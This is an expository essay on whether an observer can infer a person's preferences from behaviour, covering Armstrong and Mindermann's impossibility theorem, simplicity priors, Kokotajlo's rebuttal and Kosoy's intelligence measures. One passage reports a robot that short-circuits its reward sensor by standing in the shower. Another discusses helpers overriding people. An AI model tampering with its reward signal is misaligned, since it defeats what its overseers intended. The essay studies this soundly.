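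This works well if people's expectations are about right. If they are not, the formula for the reward shows where the error goes. The true reward satisfies r = log π + V − γE[V(s′)] with the average taken over what the agent expects. An analyst who averages over the true probabilities, and uses the same V, arrives at

r plus γ times (the value she expects next − the value she should expect next).

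An analyst who assumes that an agent's beliefs are accurate will mistake misplaced optimism about an action for a taste for it. Suppose a woman buys lottery tickets because she thinks she has a 0.4 per cent chance of winning a prize next week worth 1,000 units to her, when the true chance is 0.1 per cent. She expects 4 units from a ticket when she should expect 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the analyst attributes the difference to 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7 units of pleasure from buying the ticket. If someone told her the real odds, she would lose interest, but the analyst's model predicts that she would go on buying, because it assumes she already knows them.

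## How one behaviour splits into different pairs of rationality and preference

The lottery analyst goes wrong by assuming too much about how the ticket buyer thinks. If he assumed nothing, he would avoid that error, but he could learn nothing from her purchases about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this with a very short argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

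### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) is what she would do if R were what she wanted. The planner contains everything about how she thinks, including her foresight, false beliefs and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for every reward function. If a chess player overrates knights, her planner returns policies that keep knights too often, whether she is trying to win or to lose.

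The observer already knows the agent's whole policy π, so he can learn nothing more by watching. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that the pair (p, R) is compatible with π, meaning that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function.

This planner describes someone whose wants have no effect on what she does. The proof needs only one such planner per reward function, so it holds even if nobody is like that, and less peculiar planners often exist too. Behaviour still constrains the planner and reward function together, so an observer who assumes one can learn about the other. In Rawat and Rust's example, analysts who assume that a tennis server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise can infer his beliefs from his choices, given some restrictions on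 the form of those beliefs.

Knowing how an agent is programmed may not help either. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button every turn. When someone outside presses a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and pressing the switch again changes it back. Perhaps the agent wants the first button pressed, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants the second button pressed, and the switch frees it from a social obligation. Or it may be fully rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. A commenter replied that biology would settle the matter, because a switch that lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness has probably damaged it. That rule may be sensible, but it relies on a fact about fitness and an assumption about what counts as damage, neither of which is part of the agent's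 policy.

### Four explanations of one player

Suppose the chess player who may overrate knights plays a match of two games. In the first she reaches an open position, where a bishop is usually stronger than a knight, and in the second a closed one, where the knight is usually stronger. In each she can trade a knight for a bishop or keep it. Her chances of winning are:

| | Trade | Keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
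| Open position | 70% | 50% |
| Closed position | 30% | 60% |

She keeps the knight both times. Let R be her chance of winning, and let R_π be a reward of 1 for keeping the knight and 0 for trading it. At least four pairs produce her policy:

| Planner | Reward function | Open position | Closed position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 0.3 to any move that keeps a knight | R | Keep (0.8 against 0.7) | Keep (0.9 against 0.3) |
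| Indifferent: returns "keep, keep" for every reward function | 0 everywhere | Keep | Keep |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | R_π | Keep (1 against 0) | Keep (1 against 0) |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −R_π | Keep (−1 against 0) | Keep (−1 against 0) |

In the first pair, the plausible one, she wants to win and has a bias. In the second, she wants nothing. In the third, she wants only to make the moves she makes, which is Shah's made-to-order function again. A greedy planner ignores later moves, so the function here can reward each move separately instead of scoring whole histories. In the fourth, she hates keeping her knights but reliably acts against her preferences, so she keeps them.

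The trick behind the fourth pair doesn't depend on R_π and works on any pair. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Applied to the plausible pair, this gives a player who wants to lose but plans as if she wanted to win, and who also overrates knights. She makes the same move in every position as the biased player who wants to win, so even someone who knew her complete policy couldn't tell which of the two she is.

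### What a helper would do

These pairs all predict the same moves, but they have different implications for what would be good for the player. Suppose a strong chess program chooses her moves in the same two positions, and maximises whichever reward function its designers attribute to her. If they choose R, the program trades in the open position and keeps the knight in the closed one, which gives her 1.3 expected wins instead of her usual 1.1. If they choose R_π, it copies her usual moves. If they choose the zero reward function, all moves are equally good.

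The regret of the program's policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward function:

| Program maximises | Open, closed | Regret if R is true | If −R is true | If R_π is true | If −R_π is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | Trade, keep | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −R | Keep, trade | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R_π | Keep, keep | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| −R_π | Trade, trade | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

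If the true reward is the zero function, the regret is always 0. The R and R_π columns use different units, so only numbers for the same reward or its negative can be compared. If she wants to win, a program that copies her leaves her 0.2 of a win worse off. If she loves having knights for their own sake, a program that corrects her play leaves her with one knight instead of the two she would have kept.

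In every row the regrets under R and −R add up to 0.5, and those under R_π and −R_π add up to 2. This happens because the value of any policy under −R is minus its value under R. The two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst that anyone could do under R, and at least one of them is half that gap or more. Now pick the reward function with the widest gap. The widest gap is also the largest regret that any policy can have, which gives the bound:

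worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

However the helper behaves, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Watching the player can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with her policy. In the chess match, rewards can range from −1 to 1 in each position, so the largest possible regret is 4. A program that always picks a definite move has a worst-case regret of 4, and one that tosses a coin in each position has a worst-case regret of 2. If the designers care only about the worst case, the program should ignore everything it knows about her and toss coins.

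Armstrong and Mindermann adapted the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see their own reward through a faulty signal. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if that reading is false, but it also does badly by leaving to bake cakes if the shower reading is correct and the cake reading is false. For every true reward function and pattern of faults, an opposite reward function with opposite faults produces the same readings. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty signal with the person's behaviour and the faults with her planner.

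A worst-case bound is a weak guide to what one should expect. A helper that gave −R a probability of one in a million would sensibly maximise R. But it couldn't have got that probability from behaviour alone, because R and −R, each with a suitable planner, predict the same behaviour. One commenter on Armstrong's post still thought the odd pairs were easy to dismiss. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have used it for self-harm. On the anti-rational reading, the commenter must have wanted the injury. This is a good reason to reject that reading, but it rests on our confidence that people don't want to be stabbed. The sandwich isn't evidence against the anti-rational pair, because that pair predicts it too. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many others remain. The commenter expected a few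 obvious assumptions to be enough, and Armstrong answered that nobody had yet stated them in enough detail.

Even a helper that has the right reward function gains by overruling the player in the open position, and in general by taking control from anyone who isn't fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy has high regret. Manipulative advertising would count as a mild case. But their definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational also counts as an override. They acknowledge that the formalism leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, which are the usual reasons for letting people make their own mistakes.

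### Why more environments don't help

Watching a rational agent in a different environment can remove a lot of ambiguity. The previous section showed this for a noisily rational player with a locked door. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents who never make a mistake, and let the experimenter choose the environments. For example, a psychologist studying a mouse can rearrange its maze. Each arrangement gives inequalities that the mouse's reward function must satisfy. If the experimenter can choose any rules for how actions lead from state to state, a few well-chosen arrangements narrow the rewards down as far as possible, and the number needed grows only logarithmically. Only the scale, the zero point and the constant reward function remain ambiguous.

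Observing different people who share a reward function can also replace observing one person in different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two such experts are enough to identify the reward function. It assumes that the experts are noisily rational, but acknowledges that real people don't follow this idealised model.

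All of these results hold the planner fixed. An observer who knows that the mouse is rational can only treat its response to a new maze as evidence about its reward, but one who doesn't know how the mouse plans can attribute the response to the planner. The proof of the theorem still works if the planner takes an environment as well as a reward function and returns the policy observed in that environment whatever the reward. Every reward function is then compatible with the behaviour in all the environments together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the conference version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, identifies this as the difference from the well-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

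The indifferent planner makes the proof easy, but the problem also arises without it. The player who wants to win and overrates by 0.3 any move that keeps a knight chooses the same moves as a rational player who wants to win but also likes knights, and values keeping one at 0.3 of a win. When deciding whether to trade a knight, both add 0.3 to the chance of winning if they keep it and compare the total with the chance of winning if they trade it. Both therefore trade the knight if keeping it lowers the chance of winning by 0.4, and keep it if the reduction is 0.2. An observer could not tell the two players apart by showing them more positions.

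A similar problem affects researchers who ask people which of two options they prefer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models each answer as depending on how much the person values the two options, how attentive she is, and a default that influences her answer. For any assumed values and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. So even when the planner has a fixed and fairly realistic form, the answers can be compatible with any values, and collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't narrow the possibilities.

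### Anchoring as a bias or a preference

The knight example has a counterpart in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, where Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that arbitrary numbers strongly influence what people will pay, an effect called anchoring. In the version described in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, postgraduate business students looked at products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. They turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar price, said whether they would pay it, and then named the price they would actually pay. The highest bidders did pay for their purchases, according to HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, and the students denied that the digits had affected them.

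Discover's *Predictably Irrational, behavioral economics in 13 chapters* reports that students whose digits were between 00 and 19 bid an average of $16.09 for a cordless keyboard, while those whose digits were 80 or higher bid an average of $55.64. Ariely and colleagues also found that people's later valuations were sensible relative to their first one, so an observer who saw only the later ones could think they came from stable preferences.

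The forum post *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* reduces the effect to a formula. A shopper who hasn't heard a number bids $25 for a keyboard, give or take some random noise. After hearing the number s, she bids on average

¾ × $25 + ¼ × s.

(The real effect was about twice as strong between the lowest and highest groups.) If the numbers average $50, her bids average $31.25, and with enough data, noise around $25 can't explain the gap. Two other explanations can, and they fit the bids equally well. In the first, the keyboard is always worth $25 to her, and an anchoring bias pulls her bid a quarter of the way towards the number. In the second, the keyboard is worth more to her after she hears a high number, and apart from the noise she bids what it is worth.

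If anchoring is a bias, the shopper is less rational and has simpler preferences than if it is a preference, in which case what she wants depends strangely on numbers she has just heard. An observer can also split the anchor's pull of one quarter between her planner and her reward function, with an eighth in each or in any other proportion. Moving more of the pull into the reward function makes her more rational and makes her preferences more complicated by the same amount, without changing her bids.

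The division matters to anyone who shops for her. Suppose she has just heard the number 90, so her average bid is $41.25, and a keyboard is on sale for $35. Buying it loses her $10 of value if anchoring is a bias, but not buying it loses her $6.25 if anchoring is a preference.

A bidder could prefer to pay prices close to a random number, absurd as that sounds, if she enjoys naming prices near numbers she has heard recently. Armstrong (2021) describes this preference in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, using an auction of milk and dark chocolate in which the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. He adds a second possible bias, from the words "sweet" and "sour" in the descriptions. If she bids more for milk chocolate, she may prefer it, she may prefer dark chocolate but be swayed by the pleasant sound of "sweet", or she may enjoy chocolate more when somebody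 calls it sweet. Anchoring can also be read as either a bias or a preference, so there are six pairs of rationality and preference that produce the same bids, and some of them differ on which chocolate she likes better.

One could try to tell the explanations apart by letting the bidder choose the number she hears. If she enjoys naming nearby prices, she should choose a low number, so that she can do so at a low price. If she has an anchoring bias and knows it, she should choose the price she would have bid anyway, and if she doesn't know it, she might choose at random. Even if she does choose at random, which looks like clear evidence of bias, someone who insists that she is rational can add another preference, for choosing at random when asked. Armstrong agrees that this looks contrived, but it looks that way to us because we already know that people want money and that they either notice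 the bias or think the number irrelevant. An observer without this knowledge would need some other reason to reject the extra preference, and the next section considers whether simplicity is such a reason.

People often find it easy to distinguish a bias from a preference. *Three anchorings* compares how a random number, a rude seller and a disgusting taste could each change what someone pays for chocolates. It predicts that almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and that of the taste a preference, and that people would disagree about the rude seller. In each case one detail changes and the price changes with it, so people can't be using the pattern of prices to tell the cases apart.

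## Whether simplicity can pick out the right pair

Someone who explains the bidder's random choice of number by a taste for choosing at random is adding an assumption only to save the theory that she is rational. Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well, seems well suited to such cases. Assuming that simple patterns are more likely is also how researchers usually get around "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning beats any other if every possible pattern in the data is equally likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption isn't enough for an observer to infer preferences.

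### Turning simplicity into odds

The description complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An observer can turn Occam's razor into a prior, which is a set of probabilities he holds before seeing any data, by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Every extra bit halves the weight. (2⁻ᴷ is also the chance of writing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit.)

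Suppose a player has opened with her king's pawn in 500 games. She may always open that way, or she may follow a rule of doing so 500 times and then switching to the queen's pawn. Both hypotheses fit the record. But a program for the switching rule has to contain the number 500, which takes about 9 bits, so that rule starts with about one five-hundredth of the weight of the simpler one. Game 501 will settle any remaining doubt between them, because they predict different openings.

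Watching more games can't settle the choice between two planner-reward pairs that are both compatible with her whole policy. If one pair is k bits longer than the other, the odds stay at 2ᵏ to 1 in favour of the shorter one, however long he watches.

### Degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair degenerate if it reproduces the policy but plainly fails to capture what the person wants. The chess match gave three examples: the indifferent planner with a reward of 0, the greedy planner with a point for each move she would make anyway, and the anti-rational planner with those points negated. They make their case against Occam's razor by first showing that these pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be, and then arguing that the pair people would endorse is longer.

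Given any compatible pair, a program needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. In most programming languages, even the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions, a comparison and a stored best value, and the anti-rational pair adds two minus signs.

Let c be the largest number of bits that any of these conversions can add. If we start from the simplest compatible pair there is, we get Proposition 7:

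K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

If the simplest pair for our chess player took 10,000 bits and c were 20, each of the three degenerate pairs would take between 10,000 and 10,020. (A real person's policy would need vastly more than 10,000 bits, and c would stay the same.)

The proof is this short because much of what it needs is built into the definition of a reasonable programming language. A language is "c-reasonable" if neither the conversions nor the negation of a whole pair ever adds more than c bits, and "reasonable" if that c seems intuitively low. Some languages fail this test, such as one invented so that the program "0" prints the pair people would endorse and every other pair takes a million bits. The complexities that any two general-purpose languages assign differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily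 large, and there is no agreed way to exclude the perverse languages. This problem affects description complexity in general. Ordinary languages have loops, comparisons and minus signs, so Proposition 7 can safely be applied to them.

Proposition 7 is also weaker than it may look, because it limits how much longer the degenerate pairs can be than the pair we want but doesn't show that they are shorter.

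### What a minus sign costs

Negating both the planner and the reward function takes only a few instructions and leaves behaviour unchanged. Negating them again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other (Proposition 8). Armstrong and Mindermann say that the two pairs have "comparable complexity" and conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

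That conclusion depends on the number of bits. Suppose the negated pair takes k more bits to describe, and ignore all other pairs. If k is 1, the odds against the negated pair are 2 to 1, so it has a probability of one third. A chess program that helps our player would still do best to maximise her chance of winning, but it would have a one in three chance of working against her. In the two-game match this mistake loses her half a win, so the program's expected regret is about 0.17. If k is 10, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the expected regret is about 0.0005, which most people would accept. Ten bits is little more than one typed character, and a definition of "comparable" with c at 10 or more covers both cases.

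So Proposition 8 doesn't by itself show that simplicity can't distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose. It would show this only if k were close to 0, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no value for k.

Which pair of planner and reward function is simplest depends on the language used to describe them. Many numerical software libraries supply a routine that finds the minimum of a function and leave anyone who wants a maximum to insert a minus sign. In a language like that, the shortest description of a chess player who tries to win may be a planner that picks the move with the lowest number, together with a function that gives her chance of losing. If a helper reads that function as her reward, it will conclude that she wants to lose and reliably acts against her own wishes. Watching more of her games won't correct the mistake, because the right pair predicts the same moves. We could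 insist on a language in which maximising comes first, and the right pair might well be much shorter in it. But we would be choosing that language because we already believe that people mostly act to get what they want.

### Charging for running time

The greedy pair is short, but it computes moves inefficiently. To choose among 30 legal moves, the planner checks the reward of each one, and each check runs the player's entire policy to see whether it would choose that move. An observer could therefore try to penalise slow programs as well as long ones.

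Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so running the policy 30 times instead of once adds only about 5 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which is a much heavier penalty. According to Proposition 10, neither measure removes the problem. Neither penalizes the indifferent pair much more than the policy itself, because the pair's planner ignores the reward and takes about as long to run as the policy does.

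The other two pairs avoid this problem if the planner can read the source code of the reward function. The code is written as a thin wrapper around the policy, in a form the planner can recognise. When the planner finds this wrapper, it runs the policy inside once and returns the result. For any other reward function, it does the usual search. It always returns the same action as before, so it is still the greedy planner, but it now runs the policy once instead of 30 times. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and it needs the extra assumption that the planner can read source code, which the indifferent pair doesn't need.

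They also reject some other repairs. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows a mixture. When our player has White, her planner ignores her reward and plays her usual moves, and when she has Black, it greedily collects a point for each usual move. This spreads the complexity over both parts without bringing the pair any closer to what she wants.

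### Why the endorsed pair might be longer

The remaining claim, Conjecture 9, is that the complexity of the intended pair is not close to the minimum. The intended pair is the one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and failings. Armstrong and Mindermann don't try to prove the conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of the intended pair, and having that definition would already solve the problem. They give three reasons for believing the conjecture.

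The intended pair must contain a lot of detail. The planner has to specify how far each anchoring number pulls each person's bid for each product, and the pull seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the intended pair we could also compute how much a person loses in every situation by not doing what is best for her. For a real person, this loss would be an intricate function. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the loss is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-rational pair it is the same at every step. That we find it easy to tell biases from wants doesn't show that the task is simple, because social skills also feel easy to us and programmers have found them very hard to write down.

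The next reason is that the policy leaves many choices open. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree too, for example about the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Together these preferences break the independence axiom, but when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers were rational, the replies differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. So a division of someone's policy into wants and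 failings also contains information about whoever made it. Each yes-or-no choice that the policy doesn't settle adds one bit to the description of the intended pair, and 30 of them would put the odds at about a billion to one against that pair, before allowing for the few bits that the degenerate pairs need.

The last reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Revealed preference, which economists use, treats every failure as a choice. Philosophers' proposals, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they agree, are too loosely defined to program. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative but not a proof.

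An earlier draft of the conference paper by Armstrong and Mindermann included a formal result, but one of the reviewers noted that it assumed what most needed an argument, namely that a person's biases are complex even for someone who already has her policy. How much the result assumed depended on a constant C, for which the draft gave no upper limit. The number of pairs that counted as among the simplest also grew exponentially with C, so if C was large, being one of them meant little. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation of the assumption, and expected the central claim to hold, but wanted more rigorous support for it. The final paper offers the claim as an informal conjecture.

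### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in a forum post that none of the three reasons shows that a program shorter than the intended pair generates the policy. The intended pair may be enormous and still be the shortest such program, since a person's policy comes from a huge, messy brain in a varied world. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that generates the policy, even if the extra information is only about which program it is. People have long searched for a simple procedure without success, but nobody has yet found a complete set of physical laws either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor can't find one.

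Kokotajlo asked readers to consider the hypothesis that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. Suppose that the 10,000-bit program for the chess player is the intended pair. The shortest program for the indifferent pair must also produce her policy, and it does so by writing out the intended pair and applying its planner to its reward. It is therefore the intended pair's program plus a wrapper. If the wrapper takes 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the intended pair. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis himself, but he held that the argument hadn't ruled it out.

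He also thought that the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, much as the observer explains a policy by a planner and a reward. Let E be everything that ever happens. One degenerate explanation has a void for its initial conditions and a single law, that E happens. Another puts all of E into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, because both can use that explanation to generate E. So if the argument shows that Occam's razor fails for preferences, it should show that it fails for physics as well.

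### Whether physics is a fair comparison

One commenter answered that we can predict behaviour without splitting it into a planner and a reward, just as we can predict events without splitting them into laws and conditions. Armstrong agreed in the same discussion. In his view, physicists do the equivalent of working out the policy, and physics has no equivalent of the separate task of dividing the policy into a planner and a reward.

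Kokotajlo replied that physics does have it, because scientists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. For example, to work out whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had been on the internet, we change the initial conditions, keep the laws and derive the consequences. With the law "E happens", the answer is that everything would have happened as it did, which is useless and possibly dangerous. The commenter accepted this and doubted that a split chosen only for brevity and fit would answer such questions. The commenter would expect a split that did answer them to reflect how physics really works, but would be astonished to learn that people really have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

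Another participant found a more specific difference. The laws of physics act on the state of the world at every moment, so the record of events shows the same laws applied to a great many inputs, but we only ever see a planner applied to one reward function. To learn a person's planner the way we learn a law, we would have to watch her pursue other rewards. This seems right, and it weakens the analogy considerably. A degenerate law that only lists past events has to get longer with each new event, unless it contains the true laws. The indifferent planner never has to get longer, because it already contains the complete policy.

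The choice between explanations also has more practical consequences for preferences than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, and general relativity is simpler, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, however, can lead an AI to do opposite things. A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One helper might infer that she doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it out of weakness. Another might infer that she wants heroin, since she would seek it out once she had tried it, and that she is making a mistake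 by avoiding it. Both accounts fit everything she does, but the two helpers would bring her different things.

This partly answers the charge that the argument proves too much. Occam's razor may be no better at choosing between indistinguishable theories in physics, but a wrong choice there usually doesn't matter. (The post concedes that it would matter to someone who cared about angels.) This reply does not answer Kokotajlo's other objection, because the intended pair might still be the shortest.

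### Does the policy already contain the biases?

Armstrong acknowledged that his first step had much stronger formal support than his second. To defend the second, he compared the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a single picture, the policy, while another unpacks into the same picture and a large, detailed one showing the person's bias in every situation. If the detailed picture isn't already implicit in the policy, the file that holds both has to be bigger.

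Kokotajlo thought that this assumed the answer. If the intended pair is the shortest program for the policy, then that program already contains the biases, and describing them in detail adds no length. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but said that someone would have to show it, and that no elementary mathematical operation on a policy yields anything like a list of biases. He also calculated how much extra information the biases require. If n programs that generate the policy are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the biases, we need log₂ n bits to specify which one we mean. The biases therefore require about 10 bits if n is about a thousand, and very few if n is small.

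Nobody knows n for any human being. Description complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object and confirm that it is the shortest. Nobody has had a person's full policy to work from, either. The failure to extract biases from behaviour by a simple rule is weak evidence, because the people who tried had only limited samples of behaviour and no way to search for its shortest description. It would also be rash to assume that the shortest program for a brain's behaviour matches a psychologist's account of it.

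Another follow-up, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, sums up the defence by saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy. A commenter objected that behaviour contains a lot of detail that has nothing to do with beliefs or preferences. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all of this behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This claim is stronger than anything in the paper. Proposition 7 puts the fully rational explanation within c bits of the simplest one, and Conjecture 9 was supposed to settle whether it is simpler than the intended pair.

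### Excluding the bad pairs by hand

Since we know what the degenerate pairs look like, we could ban them. Armstrong estimated that this would take two bits of information, but expected it to achieve little because other pairs that are almost as degenerate would take their place. For example, if we ban planners that ignore the reward function, the next candidate is a planner that ignores it in every position except one. Banning that takes more information, and by the time we have excluded everything objectionable, we have more or less specified the intended pair ourselves. This is plausible, but it also rests on Conjecture 9, because there would be nothing to ban if the intended pair were the shortest.

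Armstrong then relied on the minus sign, which is a problem even if Conjecture 9 is false. Kokotajlo objected that we can put a double negation into any theory, so if this trick defeated Occam's razor, it would do so everywhere. Armstrong answered only that the razor does work elsewhere, and that this shows preferences are different. The angel example gives a better answer, because a double negation in physics changes no prediction and is therefore harmless. But Kokotajlo's objection also has some force against Proposition 8. A theory with two extra minus signs is usually longer than one without them, so a search that tries shorter theories first finds the plain one first. How confident we can then be in the plain one depends on k, which depends on the language.

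One participant suggested that the problem was looking only at behaviour. People also tell us things, such as that they would be exercising if they were more rational, and an explanation should fit those statements too. But a policy covers everything a person does, including what she says, so the indifferent pair already predicts that she will say she wants to win. Armstrong replied that a statement is an act, and that we need a further assumption before we can treat it as true. In his research agenda, he tries to supply such assumptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, and people have to build in the right assumptions and definitions.

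We do seem to use something like Occam's razor when we judge other people. Kokotajlo gave the example of a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and gives it to ineffective charities. We can explain each of these facts separately and go on believing that he cares. Or we can suppose that he wants people to think he cares, which explains all of them at once, and most of us would find that more likely. This is a fair example of simplicity at work on preferences. But both explanations take it for granted that the man acts more or less sensibly on what he wants. With the planner roughly fixed, the simpler reward function is often the better guess. (Kosoy's suggestion that simpler utility functions should get extra weight, which comes up in the next section, also concerns the utility function and not the pair.)

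Simplicity helps much less in deciding whether something belongs in the planner or in the reward. In the earlier example, one player overrates by 0.3 any move that keeps a knight, and her rational double likes knights that much. A program for either player needs the chance of winning, the number 0.3, a test for knights and an instruction to pick the move with the highest total. The programs differ in whether they put the 0.3 for knights in the planner or in the reward, and neither is the other with an extra step added. One program might be a bit or two shorter than the other in one language and a bit or two longer in another.

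Kokotajlo suspected that the shortest program for a person's behaviour would have many components rather than divide neatly into a planner and a reward. We would then have to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass.

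## Measuring how intelligent an agent is relative to each utility function

We can read a chess player's moves as an attempt to win or to lose, but most players are far better at winning than at losing. In the 2014 exchange with Armstrong, Kosoy proposed to build on this by rating an agent's intelligence relative to every possible utility function and attributing to her the one by which she rates highest. The observer needs a way to score how well she does, but no theory of how she thinks.

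### Outdoing a random agent

Let I(A, U) be the intelligence of agent A relative to the utility function U. Kosoy's first formula picks the U that maximises

Pr[I(A, U) > I(R, U)],

where R is a random agent. We can't simply pick the U with the highest I(A, U), because doubling every utility might double the score without changing what the agent wants. A probability has no such units. The comparison with R also discounts goals that anybody would achieve. If U is constant, all agents tie and the probability is 0.

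Take the player who kept her knight in both games of the earlier match. If R tosses a coin in each position, it follows each of four policies with equal probability, and the formula gives:

| Utility function | Policies she outdoes | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her chance of winning | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Her chance of losing | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| A point for each knight she keeps | 3 of 4 | 75% |

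The formula ranks winning above losing, but it ranks the function made to fit her policy first. No function can score above 75 per cent, because R matches her policy a quarter of the time. Every function for which her policy is the only best one scores exactly 75 per cent. That also includes a function that combines a wish to win with a fondness for knights, each worth 0.3 of a win.

So Kosoy needed to give simple utility functions the extra weight discussed in the exchange. Another reason to do so was that an infinite set of functions may have no best member. A softer version of the rule would keep all the functions and weight each by the agent's intelligence relative to it, much as physicists weight the states of a gas by their energy. Kosoy offered all this as a research direction and said the final formula was still missing.

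### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formula also needs a definition of I. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up an agent's expected score V in every computable environment μ, with more weight on simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

An agent that does well in many environments gets a higher total score than one that has mastered a single game. The environment normally provides the score, but we can make the measure relative to a utility function U by using U to score the agent instead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible total.

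The weights depend on the programming language, and some choices of language can badly distort the measure. Suppose that in some language the simplest environment has 90 per cent of the total weight. In that environment, an agent gets full marks as long as it only presses the first button, but gets nothing ever again once it presses another. An agent that always presses the first button scores at least 0.9, while one that starts with another button scores at most 0.1, however well it does elsewhere. The most intelligent agent by this measure therefore presses one button for ever, to avoid a penalty that matters only because of the choice of language. Kosoy gives this kind of case as a reason to want a different measure.

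Even in a sensible language, the measure holds beliefs fixed, so someone who reasons well from unusual beliefs will look stupid relative to what she actually wants, and perhaps more intelligent relative to some other goal.

### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy later asked when a policy counts as goal-directed at all. Every policy is optimal for some beliefs and some utility function, as Shah's made-to-order function shows, so this kind of optimality is too weak a condition.

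We could require the policy to be much more complex than the beliefs and the utility function that explain it. If we measure complexity by description length alone, this seems to exclude every policy, because a policy that is the best one for U and beliefs ζ can be described as "the best policy for U and ζ", which is only slightly longer than a description of U and ζ. But a short description may take a lot of computation to carry out, as "the best move in chess" does. Kosoy therefore used a measure C, in bits, which is a weighted sum of the program's length, the memory it needs and the logarithms of its running times. C includes both the resources used to prepare a policy, as in training, and those used to run it. With a weight of 1, searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n bits of the answer into the program.

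A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with

E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π]

also satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

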